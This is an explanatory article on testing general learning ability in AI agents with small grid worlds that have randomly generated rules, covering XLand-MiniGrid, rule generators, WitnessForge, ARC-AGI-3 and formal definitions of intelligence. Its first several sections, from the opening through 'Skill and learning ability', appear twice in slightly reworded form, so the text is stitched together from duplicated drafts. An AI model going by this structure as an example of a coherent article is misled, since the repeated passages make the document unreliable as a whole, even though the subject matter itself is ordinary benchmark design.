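# Testing general learning ability in AI agents with small, randomly generated worlds

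## What these tests are and why they are built small

A grid world is a simulated world made of square cells, in which an agent (the program under test) takes one action at a time, such as stepping forward, turning or picking something up. Some tests of artificial intelligence use grid worlds with randomly generated rules. The agent is not told the rules, so it has to work them out by acting and watching what changes, then use them to reach a goal. Its score reflects how well it does this. Because the next world will have different rules, designers mean the score to measure how well the agent learns rather than how well it plays a game it has practised. Some of the agents tested have learned everything they can do from rewards in similar worlds. Others are large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots.

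### A world of 25 cells

A very small example has five rows, five columns and three objects.

```
         col 1  col 2  col 3  col 4  col 5
row 1      .      .      .      .      .
row 2      .      .      .      S      .
row 3      .      P      .      .      .
row 4      .      .      B      .      .
row 5      .      .      ^      .      .
```

B is a red ball, S a blue square and P a green pyramid. The agent (^) faces up the page. It is given the goal of having a yellow key beside the green pyramid, but there is no key. It isn't told the world's one rule: when the ball and the square are on neighbouring cells (diagonals do not count), both vanish and a yellow key appears where the agent last put an object down. The example is a simplified version of the worlds that *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) offers for training and testing agents. It uses the same six actions: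 move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, put down, and toggle, which opens and closes things. The agent can carry one object at a time. It sees nine cells, which cover its own row and the two rows ahead, from one column to its left to one column to its right.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up | The agent holds the ball. |
| 2 | Move forward | The agent stands in row 4. The square comes into view. |
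| 3 | Put down | The ball lands beside the pyramid. Nothing happens. |
| 4 | Pick up | The agent holds the ball again. |
| 5 | Move forward | The agent stands in row 3. |
| 6 | Put down | The ball lands beside the square. Both vanish and a key appears. |
| 7 | Pick up | The agent holds the key. |
| 8 | Move forward | The agent stands in row 2. |
| 9 | Turn left | The agent faces column 2. |
| 10 | Put down | The key lands directly above the pyramid, which meets the goal. |

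This run illustrates most of the field's basic vocabulary. The nine visible cells are the agent's observation. The world is partially observable because the agent sees only part of it. The square was there from the start, but the agent could not see it until step 2. The reward is a number that the world returns after each action. XLand-MiniGrid follows the look and conventions of an older package, MiniGrid. In MiniGrid, the agent gets a positive reward if it succeeds within a step limit and zero otherwise, according to *BabyAI* (2018), a language-learning platform built on the package. Under that scheme, the agent gets zero reward for steps 1 to 9. An episode is one run, from the starting position to success or the step limit.

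A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. A policy that reacts only to the current observation would do badly here, since after step 3 it would have no record that it had just tried the pyramid. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reviews tests of agents in worlds they did not train on, therefore lets the policy depend on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards, so that the agent can adapt while it plays.

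A second episode keeps the same rule but puts the objects in new places. An agent that has learned the rule can skip the experiment in steps 3 and 4, but one that just repeats its ten actions from the first episode will probably put the ball down with no other object next to it.

### Level, rules and goal

A generator can vary three things in such a world: the level (the layout of walls, objects and starting positions), the rules (what changes into what) and the goal (what earns the reward). The survey formally defines a family of worlds as one decision problem with an extra variable, the context, which stays constant during an episode but can change between episodes. The context can affect the distribution of starting states (the level), the transition function T, which gives the next state for each action (the rules), or the reward function R (the goal). It can also change how the world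 looks to the agent, for example through different colours, but this matters more for tests of vision than it does here.

If only the level changes, one procedure works in every level: carry the ball to the square and the key to the pyramid. The agent can learn that procedure entirely during training. In a new level, it still has to learn where the objects are, but it then uses a procedure it already knows.

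Let the rules change, so that the key now comes from setting the ball against a wall, and the situation is different. Two worlds can look the same cell for cell and call for different actions, so no fixed mapping from the opening view to a course of action is right in both. The agent has to find out which world it is in and put together its procedure on the spot. A change of goal has a similar effect. If the agent knows the goal, it must build a new plan out of familiar rules; if not, it must discover the goal through reward, much as it discovers a rule. (An agent that has already practised every goal the generator can produce may only be recalling a plan, so changing the goal is necessary for this kind of test but not enough.)

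As of 2021, tests that vary the level were much more common. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone. The survey attributes this to engineering effort, since rearranging objects is easy, while changing the rules requires a simulator with adjustable rules.

A good test of rule learning also varies the level, so that memorizing a route doesn't help. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds, ten of them grids, each with sixteen layouts under one set of rules. Replaying one layout's solution on another reaches the goal in at most 5% of cases. Consecutive attempts always use different layouts, so only knowledge of the rules carries over.

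Other tests apply the same idea to different games. *UltraHorizon* (2025) includes a 10 by 10 grid on which five letters have hidden effects on score or energy. These effects stay the same from game to game, and the agent must describe them at the end. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) uses a game in which the player sorts nine coloured shapes from a 6 by 6 board into four corner buckets and must infer what each bucket accepts.

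### Skill and learning ability

An agent can score well in a game without being good at learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a developer who knows the task in advance can give a system any level of skill at it, through either built-in knowledge or practice. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example of built-in knowledge. Neither the program nor what its makers learned in building it carried over to anything beyond similar board games. To illustrate practice, Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations together with good actions and treats each new situation like the nearest stored one. The way the table measures nearness determines how far it can generalize, and more data does not change that. The table can still master any video game for which its developer can generate unlimited practice, because with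 enough entries some stored situation is always close by.

We can usually infer a person's general ability from their skill at a task. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that also help with other tasks. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine that reached the same skill in a different way. His example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of simulated play. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

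The argument also counts against tests with random levels. Chollet says these test local generalization, his term for handling new samples from a known distribution, and he points out that a developer who has the level generator can produce as many practice levels as they want. As far as I can see, the argument applies to tests with random rules too.

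## What these tests are and why they are built small

A grid world is a simulated world made of square cells, in which an agent (the program under test) takes one discrete action at a time, such as stepping forward, turning or picking something up. Some tests of artificial intelligence use grid worlds with randomly generated rules. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to work them out by acting and watching what changes, and use them to reach a goal. Its score reflects how well it does this. Because the next world will have different rules, designers intend the score to measure how well the agent learns rather than how well it plays a game it has practised. Some of the agents tested have learned everything they can do from rewards in similar worlds. Others are large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots.

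### A world of 25 cells

A very small example has five rows, five columns and three objects.

```
         col 1  col 2  col 3  col 4  col 5
row 1      .      .      .      .      .
row 2      .      .      .      S      .
row 3      .      P      .      .      .
row 4      .      .      B      .      .
row 5      .      .      ^      .      .
```

B is a red ball, S a blue square and P a green pyramid. The agent (^) faces up the page. Its goal is to have a yellow key next to the green pyramid, and it knows this, but there is no key yet. It doesn't know the world's one hidden rule, which is that when the ball and the square are on neighbouring cells (diagonals do not count), both vanish and a yellow key appears where the agent last put an object down. This example simplifies the worlds that *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) offers for training and testing agents, and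 it uses the same six actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, put down, and toggle, which opens and closes things. The agent can carry one object at a time. It sees nine cells, which cover its own row and the two rows ahead, from one column to its left to one column to its right.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up | The agent holds the ball. |
| 2 | Move forward | The agent stands in row 4. The square comes into view. |
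| 3 | Put down | The ball lands beside the pyramid. Nothing happens. |
| 4 | Pick up | The agent holds the ball again. |
| 5 | Move forward | The agent stands in row 3. |
| 6 | Put down | The ball lands beside the square. Both vanish and a key appears. |
| 7 | Pick up | The agent holds the key. |
| 8 | Move forward | The agent stands in row 2. |
| 9 | Turn left | The agent faces column 2. |
| 10 | Put down | The key lands directly above the pyramid, which meets the goal. |

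This run illustrates most of the field's basic vocabulary. The nine visible cells are the agent's observation. The world is partially observable because the agent sees only part of it at a time. The square was there from the start, but the agent had no sign of it until step 2. The reward is a number that the world returns after each action. XLand-MiniGrid follows the look and conventions of an older package, MiniGrid. *BabyAI* (2018), which describes a language-learning platform built on MiniGrid, reports that a MiniGrid agent gets a positive reward if it succeeds within a step limit and zero otherwise. Under this scheme, steps 1 to 9 earn nothing. An episode is one run from the starting position to success or the step limit.

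A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. A policy that reacts only to the current observation would do badly here, because after step 3 it would have no record of what it had already tried. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reviews tests of agents in worlds they did not train on, therefore lets the policy depend on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards, so that the agent can adapt while it plays.

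In a second episode, the rule is the same but the objects are in new places. An agent that has learned the rule can skip the experiment in steps 3 and 4, while one that repeats the ten actions it stored will probably put the ball down with no object beside it.

### Level, rules and goal

A generator can vary three things in such a world: the level, which is the specific layout of walls, objects and starting positions; the rules, which determine what changes into what; and the goal, which determines what earns the reward. In the survey's formal scheme, a family of worlds is one decision problem with an extra variable, the context, which stays constant during an episode but can change between episodes. The context can affect the distribution of starting states (the level), the transition function T (the rules), which gives the next state for each action, or the reward function R (the goal).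 It can also change how the world looks to the agent, for example by swapping colours, but this mainly tests vision.

If only the level changes, carrying the ball to the square and the key to the pyramid works in every level. The agent can learn this procedure entirely during training. In a new level, it only has to learn where the objects are and apply the procedure it already knows.

Let the rules change, so that the key now comes from setting the ball against a wall, and the situation is different. Two worlds can look the same cell for cell and call for different actions, so no fixed plan is right in both. The agent has to find out which world it is in and put together its procedure on the spot. A change of goal has a similar effect. If the agent knows the goal, it must build a new plan out of familiar rules; if not, it must discover the goal through reward, much as it discovers a rule.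 (An agent that has already practised every goal the generator can produce may only be recalling a plan, so a varying goal does not guarantee that anything new is going on.)

In 2021, tests that vary the level were much more common than tests that vary the rules. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone. According to the survey, the reason is engineering effort, since rearranging objects is easy but changing the rules requires a simulator with adjustable rules.

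A good test of rule learning also varies the layout, so that memorizing a route doesn't help. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds, ten of which are grids. Each world has sixteen layouts that share one set of rules. Replaying one layout's solution on another reaches the goal in at most 5% of cases. Consecutive attempts always use different layouts, so only knowledge of the rules carries over.

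Other tests use the same idea. *UltraHorizon* (2025) includes a 10 by 10 grid on which five letters have hidden effects on score or energy. These effects stay the same from game to game, and the agent must describe them at the end. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the main environment in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026), the player moves nine objects of various shapes and colours from a 6 by 6 board into four corner buckets and has to infer which objects each bucket accepts.

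### Skill and learning ability

A high score in a game doesn't by itself show that the player learns well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a developer who knows the task in advance can give a system any level of skill at it through built-in knowledge or practice. IBM's Deep Blue, an example of built-in knowledge, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor what its makers learned in building it carried over to anything beyond similar board games. Chollet illustrates practice with a lookup table that stores situations together with good actions and treats each new situation like the nearest stored one. How far the table can generalize depends on how it measures nearness, not on how much data it has. It can still master any video game for which its developer can generate unlimited practice, because with enough entries some stored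 situation is always close by.

We can usually infer a person's general ability from their skill at a task. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for other things too. This reasoning fails for a machine that acquired the skill in a different way. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

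Chollet makes the same complaint about tests with random levels. He classes them as tests of local generalization, his term for handling new samples from a known distribution. He points out that developers who have the level generator can use it to create as many practice levels as they want.

Random rules have this problem too. Nikulin and colleagues publish their rulesets in batches of one to three million, and a developer can train an agent on them. Such training teaches the agent to discover rules of this kind, which is a broader skill than playing one game and surely closer to learning ability. How much closer depends on how varied the rules are and how much the test rules differ from the training rules, which is why Chollet's formal measure of intelligence takes prior knowledge and experience into account.

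### From fixed games to random rules

Designers adopted random rules after agents had scored well on two simpler kinds of test mostly by memorizing. In the 2010s researchers commonly compared agents on Atari 2600 games, using a package called the Arcade Learning Environment. In almost all of these games, the same actions from the start always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploited this. It kept a tree of everything it had tried and followed the best path so far, with an occasional random departure. By one way of scoring, it beat the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games. The experimenters then made the emulator ignore the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. On the game Asterix, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308, while the average for DQN,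 a neural network that learns to play from the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123.

The next remedy was to generate levels at random. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, first showed why this was needed. They trained an agent on one hand-made level of a game modelled on Zelda, where it scored 6.97 out of 8. On three of the four other hand-made levels, it scored less than an agent that acted at random. Training on generated levels helped, but an agent could still overfit to the generator. In a Frogger-like game, their best agent won 57% of difficult generated levels but none of the levels that people had designed.

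In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many training levels agents need to generalize to new ones. In CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game they created, agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. OpenAI's later Procgen suite applies the same method to a range of games.

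All of these worlds had fixed rules. Nikulin and colleagues note that MiniGrid's rules are fixed too, although its goal sometimes changes. XLand, a three-dimensional world from DeepMind, varied rules, goals and levels together, and XLand-MiniGrid does the same in a grid world.

### Why designers keep the worlds small

Speed is the most pressing reason to use small worlds for agents that learn from reward, because such an agent needs thousands of different tasks before it adapts well to a new one. Nikulin and colleagues report that a single training run of DeepMind's adaptive agent in XLand took five weeks, and outsiders could not have repeated it anyway because XLand is not public. The grid version that Nikulin and colleagues built simulates millions of steps per second, and tens of millions across several graphics processors. Simulator speed hardly matters for language models, which are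 far slower than any grid, but the remaining reasons apply to both kinds of agent.

Small worlds leave out details that are irrelevant to the test. *Griddly* (Bamford, Huang and Lucas, 2021), a toolkit for building grid games, gives the example of pushing a block. On a grid the block simply moves one square, while in a physical world the agent would have to deal with friction, mass, heat and the forces in its own joints before it could start planning. Meta AI's *MiniHack* (2021) makes a related argument that when an agent fails in a full commercial-style game, it is hard to tell whether it failed at exploring, remembering, or working out which of its earlier actions had earned the reward. The survey also argues that visually simple worlds are complex enough for most questions that are not about vision.

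Small worlds can also be built to require no outside knowledge. This matters most for language models, which are trained on text about nearly everything. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn2Play Bench* that when a model improves at a familiar task, no one can tell whether it learned something new or only recalled its training. Their text games therefore have odd rules, such as one where players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Liu gives objects random made-up names and bans meaningful words from the screen.

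The designer of a small world knows all its rules, which makes it easier to trace why an agent failed. In a larger game, an agent that never learned a rule might look the same as one that learned it but planned badly. Liu's worlds come with 323 separately stated facts, five to eight per world, and a program that solves every layout from the rules. All the rules of a world fit into a note of 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without the note and in 95.8% with it. So when that model fails without the note, it lacks knowledge of the rules rather than the ability to play. The gap is partly a result of selection, because Liu included only worlds in which this model did well with the note and badly without it, and the inference is less secure for other models. In one of the games Li and colleagues tested, an agent learned how to assign guests to safe rooms in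 a haunted inn but failed to plan ahead and left a later guest with nowhere to go.

A drawback of small worlds is that an agent may succeed by trying everything. The 25-cell world has three objects, which make only three pairs, so an agent could test them all without any insight. Ten objects would make 45 pairs. By default, Nikulin and colleagues limit an episode to three times the number of cells, which would allow 75 steps here, far too many for so easy a puzzle. They also add rules that use up objects the agent needs. If the ball and the pyramid had destroyed each other on contact, step 3 would have made the goal unreachable for the rest of the episode. Liu sets the move limit so that the solver, which knows the rules, uses 55 to 70% of the available moves, and rejects any world in which random play reaches the goal more than twice in 2,000 attempts.

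## How random rules and goals are generated

A program that invents rules at random can easily produce a world that is unsolvable or can be solved by luck. XLand-MiniGrid avoids unsolvable worlds by working backwards from the goal, and it adds traps to penalize blind trial and error. Other generators randomize more basic parts of the world, or produce many candidates and discard most of them.

### Working backwards from the goal

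Nikulin and colleagues closely followed the procedure of DeepMind's XLand. It treats a ruleset as a tree with the goal at the top, in which each rule makes an object that the rule or goal above it needs. The generator goes through these steps:

1. Pick a kind of goal, with equal chances for each kind, and the objects it involves.
2. For each object the goal needs, pick a rule that produces it. Choose the rule's own inputs from objects that the tree does not use yet.
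3. Treat those inputs the same way, and continue to a set depth. At each rule there is a small chance that the branch ends early, which is called pruning.
4. List the inputs of the lowest rules as starting objects. The agent has to make everything else.
5. Add distractors. Some are objects that no rule uses. Others are rules that take an object from the tree and never give back anything useful.
6. At the start of every episode, put the starting objects in random positions. The rules and the goal stay the same until the experimenter loads another ruleset.

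The generator has eleven kinds of rule and fourteen kinds of goal. A rule can apply when the agent holds an object, when it stands next to one, or when two objects are on neighbouring cells. Some versions of the nearness rules also require a direction, such as one object directly above the other. Goals test similar conditions but change nothing, and a few specify an exact position on the grid.

Ten colours and seven shapes give 70 distinct objects. The tree uses each object only once, so the number of objects limits its depth. In the worst case, every rule has two inputs, so a goal with two objects needs 4 objects in the layer below, then 8, 16 and 32. These five layers use 62 objects, and a sixth would need 64 more. Nikulin and colleagues therefore give five as the current maximum. Within this limit, they vary the tree's shape by pruning, so some rulesets have many short branches and others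 have one long chain.

Building the tree also lets a program read the solution from it. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to compute the exact sequence of subgoals for every ruleset, then turns the sequence into sentences for training an agent.

### One ruleset in detail

Nikulin and colleagues illustrate their rules with a world in which the agent must get a red circle next to a green circle, but no red circle exists at the start.

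```
GOAL  red circle beside green circle
  |
  +-- red circle: comes from blue pyramid beside purple square
  |     +-- blue pyramid    (on the grid at the start)
  |     +-- purple square   (on the grid at the start)
  |
  +-- green circle          (on the grid at the start)

TRAP  purple square beside yellow circle: the square is lost
```

The agent picks up the blue pyramid and puts it down beside the purple square. Both disappear, and a red circle appears in place of one of them. The agent then carries the red circle to the green circle, which meets the goal.

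If the agent puts the purple square beside the yellow circle instead, it loses the only purple square and can no longer make a red circle in that episode. The agent can't predict this from the yellow circle's appearance, so making the mistake once is only bad luck. The square comes back at the next reset, and an agent that repeats the mistake has not learned from the first episode.

The generator could also start from the objects. *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning* (Brennan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an open three-dimensional counterpart to XLand. Its generator starts with a set of initial objects, picks a condition and an effect, works out which objects would then exist, and repeats. The last rule in the chain gives the reward. The paper's example has a similar trap, in which a grey pyramid and an orange sphere destroy each other on contact, leaving the agent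 without the sphere it needs.

In both cases the rules form a chain that leads to the reward, but the level can still make the task impossible, for instance if a wall separates the agent from an object it needs. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) studies this problem in MiniGrid levels and introduces ATLAS, a method that generates tasks and levels together to train agents. ATLAS did far better than random sampling, especially where a randomly paired task and level were unlikely to be solvable.

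### Rules stored as numbers

XLand-MiniGrid is fast because it uses JAX, a software library that compiles a program so that thousands of copies can run side by side on a graphics processor. Nikulin and colleagues store each rule as a row of numbers, so new rules don't require new program code, as they normally would. The first number gives the kind of rule, and the next numbers give the objects. Filler at the end keeps all rows the same length.

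In their numbering, the rule for two neighbouring objects is 3. A pyramid is 7, a square 6 and a ball (the circle in the drawings) 5. Blue is 5, purple 6 and red 3. Writing each object as its shape followed by its colour turns the main rule of the example into this row:

```
kind   first object      second object      product
 3     7 5               6 6                5 3
       blue pyramid      purple square      red ball
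```

The goal is encoded as `4, 5 3, 5 4`, where `4` is the nearness goal, `5 3` is the red ball, and `5 4` is the green ball. To change the rules between episodes, the simulator loads different rows. The compiled program already contains the code for every kind of rule and uses the first number in a row to choose which code to run. It checks a rule only after an action that could trigger it, so it checks this rule only after the agent puts something down.

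The drawback is that adding a new kind of rule requires changing the source code, because the random generation only combines existing kinds.

The procedure that builds the trees is too irregular to run efficiently in JAX, so Nikulin and colleagues ran it in advance and published the resulting rulesets. Generating large sets took more than five hours, much of it spent removing duplicates. There are four benchmarks with a million rulesets each, and the two hardest also have versions with three million.

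| Benchmark | Layers of rules below the goal | Chance of pruning | Dead-end rules | Unused objects | Maximum number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 30% | up to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 10% | up to 3 | 2 | 9 |
| High | 3 | 10% | up to 4 | 1 | 18 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. With two inputs per rule and no pruning, three layers hold 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rules, and four dead ends bring the total to 18, the maximum that Nikulin and colleagues report. Most rulesets in the high benchmark have fewer, because many rules take only one input and some branches end early.

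A million rulesets can be much less varied than one might expect. The trivial benchmark has no rules, so its million entries differ only in the goal and in which objects are present.

### Random tables of states and rewards

Miconi (2023), in *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks*, randomly generates more basic worlds, which have a few numbered states and no objects or positions. In each state the agent sees a symbol or nothing and chooses between two actions. A table gives the probability of each next state, and an ordered list of rules determines the reward, with later rules overriding earlier ones.

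Some entries are variables, and the program draws new values for them whenever the agent starts a new task, so the agent has to learn something each time. The simplest example is a pair of slot machines whose chances of paying out change from task to task. In another example, modelled on the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments, each task has two new objects. They appear repeatedly in random order, and the agent must find out which one to select.

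Nikulin and colleagues generate millions of rulesets within one family, in which the agent always looks for objects that react with each other. Miconi's program generates the families themselves. One of them turned out by chance to resemble a game with a key and a door:

| State | What the agent sees | After action 0 | After action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A symbol that changes with each task | State 1 or 2 | State 2 |
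| 1 | Nothing | State 1 or 2 | State 3 |
| 2 (door) | Another symbol that changes with each task | State 0, 1 or 3 | State 0, 1 or 3 |
| 3 | A symbol that stays the same | State 1 | State 1 |

Where the table lists several states, each is equally likely. For each task, the program picks state 1, 2 or 3 at random as the key state. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches state 2, provided it has already visited the key state.

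The agent doesn't need to learn where the key is. State 2 sends it to one of the other three states at random, so an agent that always heads for state 2 soon visits all of them and finds the key along the way. Knowing the key's location would only save a few steps at the start.

Miconi warns about the extreme version of this, in which one policy is best for every task in the family. Once the agent has found that policy, it has nothing left to learn. He proposes to filter out such families by drawing several tasks, calculating the best policy for each and trying it on all the others. Let R_k(π_j) be the reward that the best policy for task j earns on task k. The filter flags a family if

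R_k(π_j) = R_k(π_k) for all tasks j and k.

The family with the key would probably pass, because the filter rejects only exact equality and knowing the key's position helps a little. A filter that also rejected near-equality would be more useful for building a test.

Miconi chose his printed examples for their interest, so it is hard to tell how common such weak families are. He says a random table would be unlikely to produce the regular structure of a map. For mazes and other grid worlds, he suggests arranging the states in a grid and allowing moves only between neighbouring cells, so a person still has to supply the geometry.

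### Rules written by a language model

Rule generators face a known trade-off between variety and quality. *General Video Game Rule Generation* (Khalifa, Green and colleagues, 2019) compared programs that write rules for simple video games. A program that constructed rules directly made a narrow range of playable games, while one that searched through many candidates made diverse games of uneven quality.

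Language models make it easy to generate varied rules, because they can turn a short description into working code for a rule that no programmer foresaw. The quality of the results then depends on how they are checked. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called WitnessForge that relies heavily on such checks. It produces puzzles in the style of the video game *The Witness*, in which the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal and submits it. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid. After a failed submission, the game highlights the path and the cells that violate a rule.

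For these puzzles, a program can list every path from start to goal that does not cross itself and apply the rule to each one. This gives every valid solution for a board, so many of the checks are exact.

The pipeline first writes a detailed specification of the rule and then independently generates two programs from it. For example, if the rule is that the path must turn at every star, the specification may not make clear what happens when a star is on the start cell, and the two programs may treat that case differently. The pipeline compares the programs on all paths across a set of test boards and uses any disagreement to revise them. If they still disagree after four rounds, it rejects the rule. Two programs written from the same specification can share a mistake, which this comparison would miss.

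Removing a rule must also enlarge the set of valid paths. Otherwise, every path to the goal already satisfies the rule, and an agent could win without learning it. A novelty check then compares the rule with an archive of earlier ones, and the pipeline discards rules that only restrict the length of the path. As Ning and colleagues acknowledge, a rule that passes these checks may still have appeared in a language model's training text.

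The levels go through separate filters. The shortest solution must take at least five actions. Simple strategies that ignore the rule, such as always moving towards the goal, must fail. Random play must have at most a 1 in 250 chance of success. The pipeline also keeps a list of plausible wrong theories, and each must conflict with the stored solution of at least one level. For example, if the path has to pass through every dot and all the dots lie along the left wall, an agent may conclude that the path has to follow the wall. A level with dots in the middle of the board rules out that theory.

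At the end, a language model that had no part in building the game plays it without being told the rule, to test whether a player can discover the rule from feedback alone. A separate audit rebuilds the filters from scratch and tries to beat the levels with new strategies. The pipeline also replays every stored solution to confirm that it works.

These checks rejected 5 of 42 candidate rules, mostly because the models that tried them could not learn them. The checks also rejected 97% of the candidate levels because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions. The 760 surviving levels therefore came from roughly 25,000 candidates.

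A valid rule can therefore still produce a poor test. On most boards the pipeline produced, an agent could have succeeded without understanding the rule, so a score from unfiltered levels would have mixed learning with luck. The 97% figure depends on the thresholds and on this type of puzzle, so it does not apply to XLand-MiniGrid, but the same problem does. The procedure used by Nikulin and colleagues removes repeated rulesets but does not measure how often random play wins. In a trivial ruleset where the goal is just to stand next to a certain object, an agent that wanders at random will often succeed.

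The low rejection rate for rules is harder to interpret. Rejecting rules that models cannot learn removes puzzles with inadequate feedback, but it can also remove fair puzzles that are too hard for current models, which a test of learning ability needs most. Ning and colleagues partly guard against inadequate feedback by using validation and test games in which people have solved every level.

### Games designed by hand

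*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by contrast, uses games designed by people. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and consists of 135 games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The foundation set up a game studio to design them. A developer writes a concept, the team reviews it, and a prototype goes through internal testing before members of the public try it. Developers worked fastest with three or four games in progress at once, because ideas, programming and testing advanced at different speeds.

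The studio's design rules allow a game to assume only the basic knowledge that people bring to any situation, such as that objects persist, that they can collide and that some of them act with a purpose. Games can't use letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Every game has at least six levels and several mechanics, and the later levels combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The studio considers it a design mistake for a game to just scale up a single mechanic.

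Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a practical test, the studio compares programs that solve the games. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lengths of two separate programs, each of which solves one game, and L₁₂ the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

L₁₂ ≤ ½ (L₁ + L₂).

If each game takes 200 lines on its own, a joint program of 200 lines or fewer would be flagged, while one of 350 lines would not. This is a lenient test. The joint program solves both games, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for either one. If L₁ and L₂ are already as short as possible, the condition holds only when they are equal and one program of that length solves both games. Programs are rarely that compact in practice, so the test will flag somewhat more than exact duplicates.

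Two XLand-MiniGrid rulesets would come close to failing it, because their solvers would share all the code for finding, carrying and placing objects and differ only in a short list of which objects to combine.

Automatic checks supplement the design rules. A player that acts at random for a million steps must not beat any level after the first. The software also builds a graph of the states it reaches in each level and the actions that connect them, and uses it to calculate or bound the chance that random play wins. That chance must not exceed 1 in 10,000, a limit 40 times as strict as the one in WitnessForge. The first level is exempt because it serves as a tutorial, and in one public game random play wins it 1 time in 355.

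Finally, ten members of the public try each game. The foundation considers a game for inclusion only if at least two of them complete every level the first time they play. Otherwise it goes back to its developer, who can use recordings of the sessions to see where people got stuck.

Some projects combine the two approaches by having people design the rules and a program vary the details. *ARC-GEN* (2025) does this for the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the collection of static grid puzzles that Chollet published with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle has its own generator, which might vary the sizes, positions and colours of boxes at random while keeping the rule that the solver has to infer. The generators can produce an unlimited number of examples, but these all follow the same 400 rules.

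The better approach depends on the agent. An agent learning from reward needs thousands of tasks, more than any studio can supply. For testing a language model, 135 carefully checked games may be enough, and more games like them would add little. Ning and colleagues found something similar when they tested a trained model on new boards for four of its training games. Its improvement mostly carried over, so they decided to concentrate on new rules instead of new levels.

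Chollet's worry about unlimited practice also applies to hand-designed games. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks and then train on the solutions. New private games can counter this. A pipeline like WitnessForge can generate them automatically, but a studio has to invent them, and the foundation says that coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them.

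## How much of the space of learnable procedures the tests cover

The worlds that any generator or studio produces cover only a small part of what an agent could have to learn. Theorists have tried to define that whole space and a fair score across it. Nobody can run these definitions as tests, but they give a standard for judging what a set of small grid worlds covers and leaves out.

### Scoring an agent across every possible world

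Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, so a grid world, a game of chess and a coin-guessing game all qualify. Their formula adds up an agent's results in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

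| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history |
| μ | One environment, as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
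| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits about one in a million. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is best. For example, the expected answer to a test question about the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

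Complexity is different from difficulty. A world with very intricate behaviour is still trivially easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the test situations go beyond what it practised. In his formal scheme, the system trains on a task and produces a program for it. The evaluation freezes that program, and the system's skill is the program's average score over all possible test runs. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

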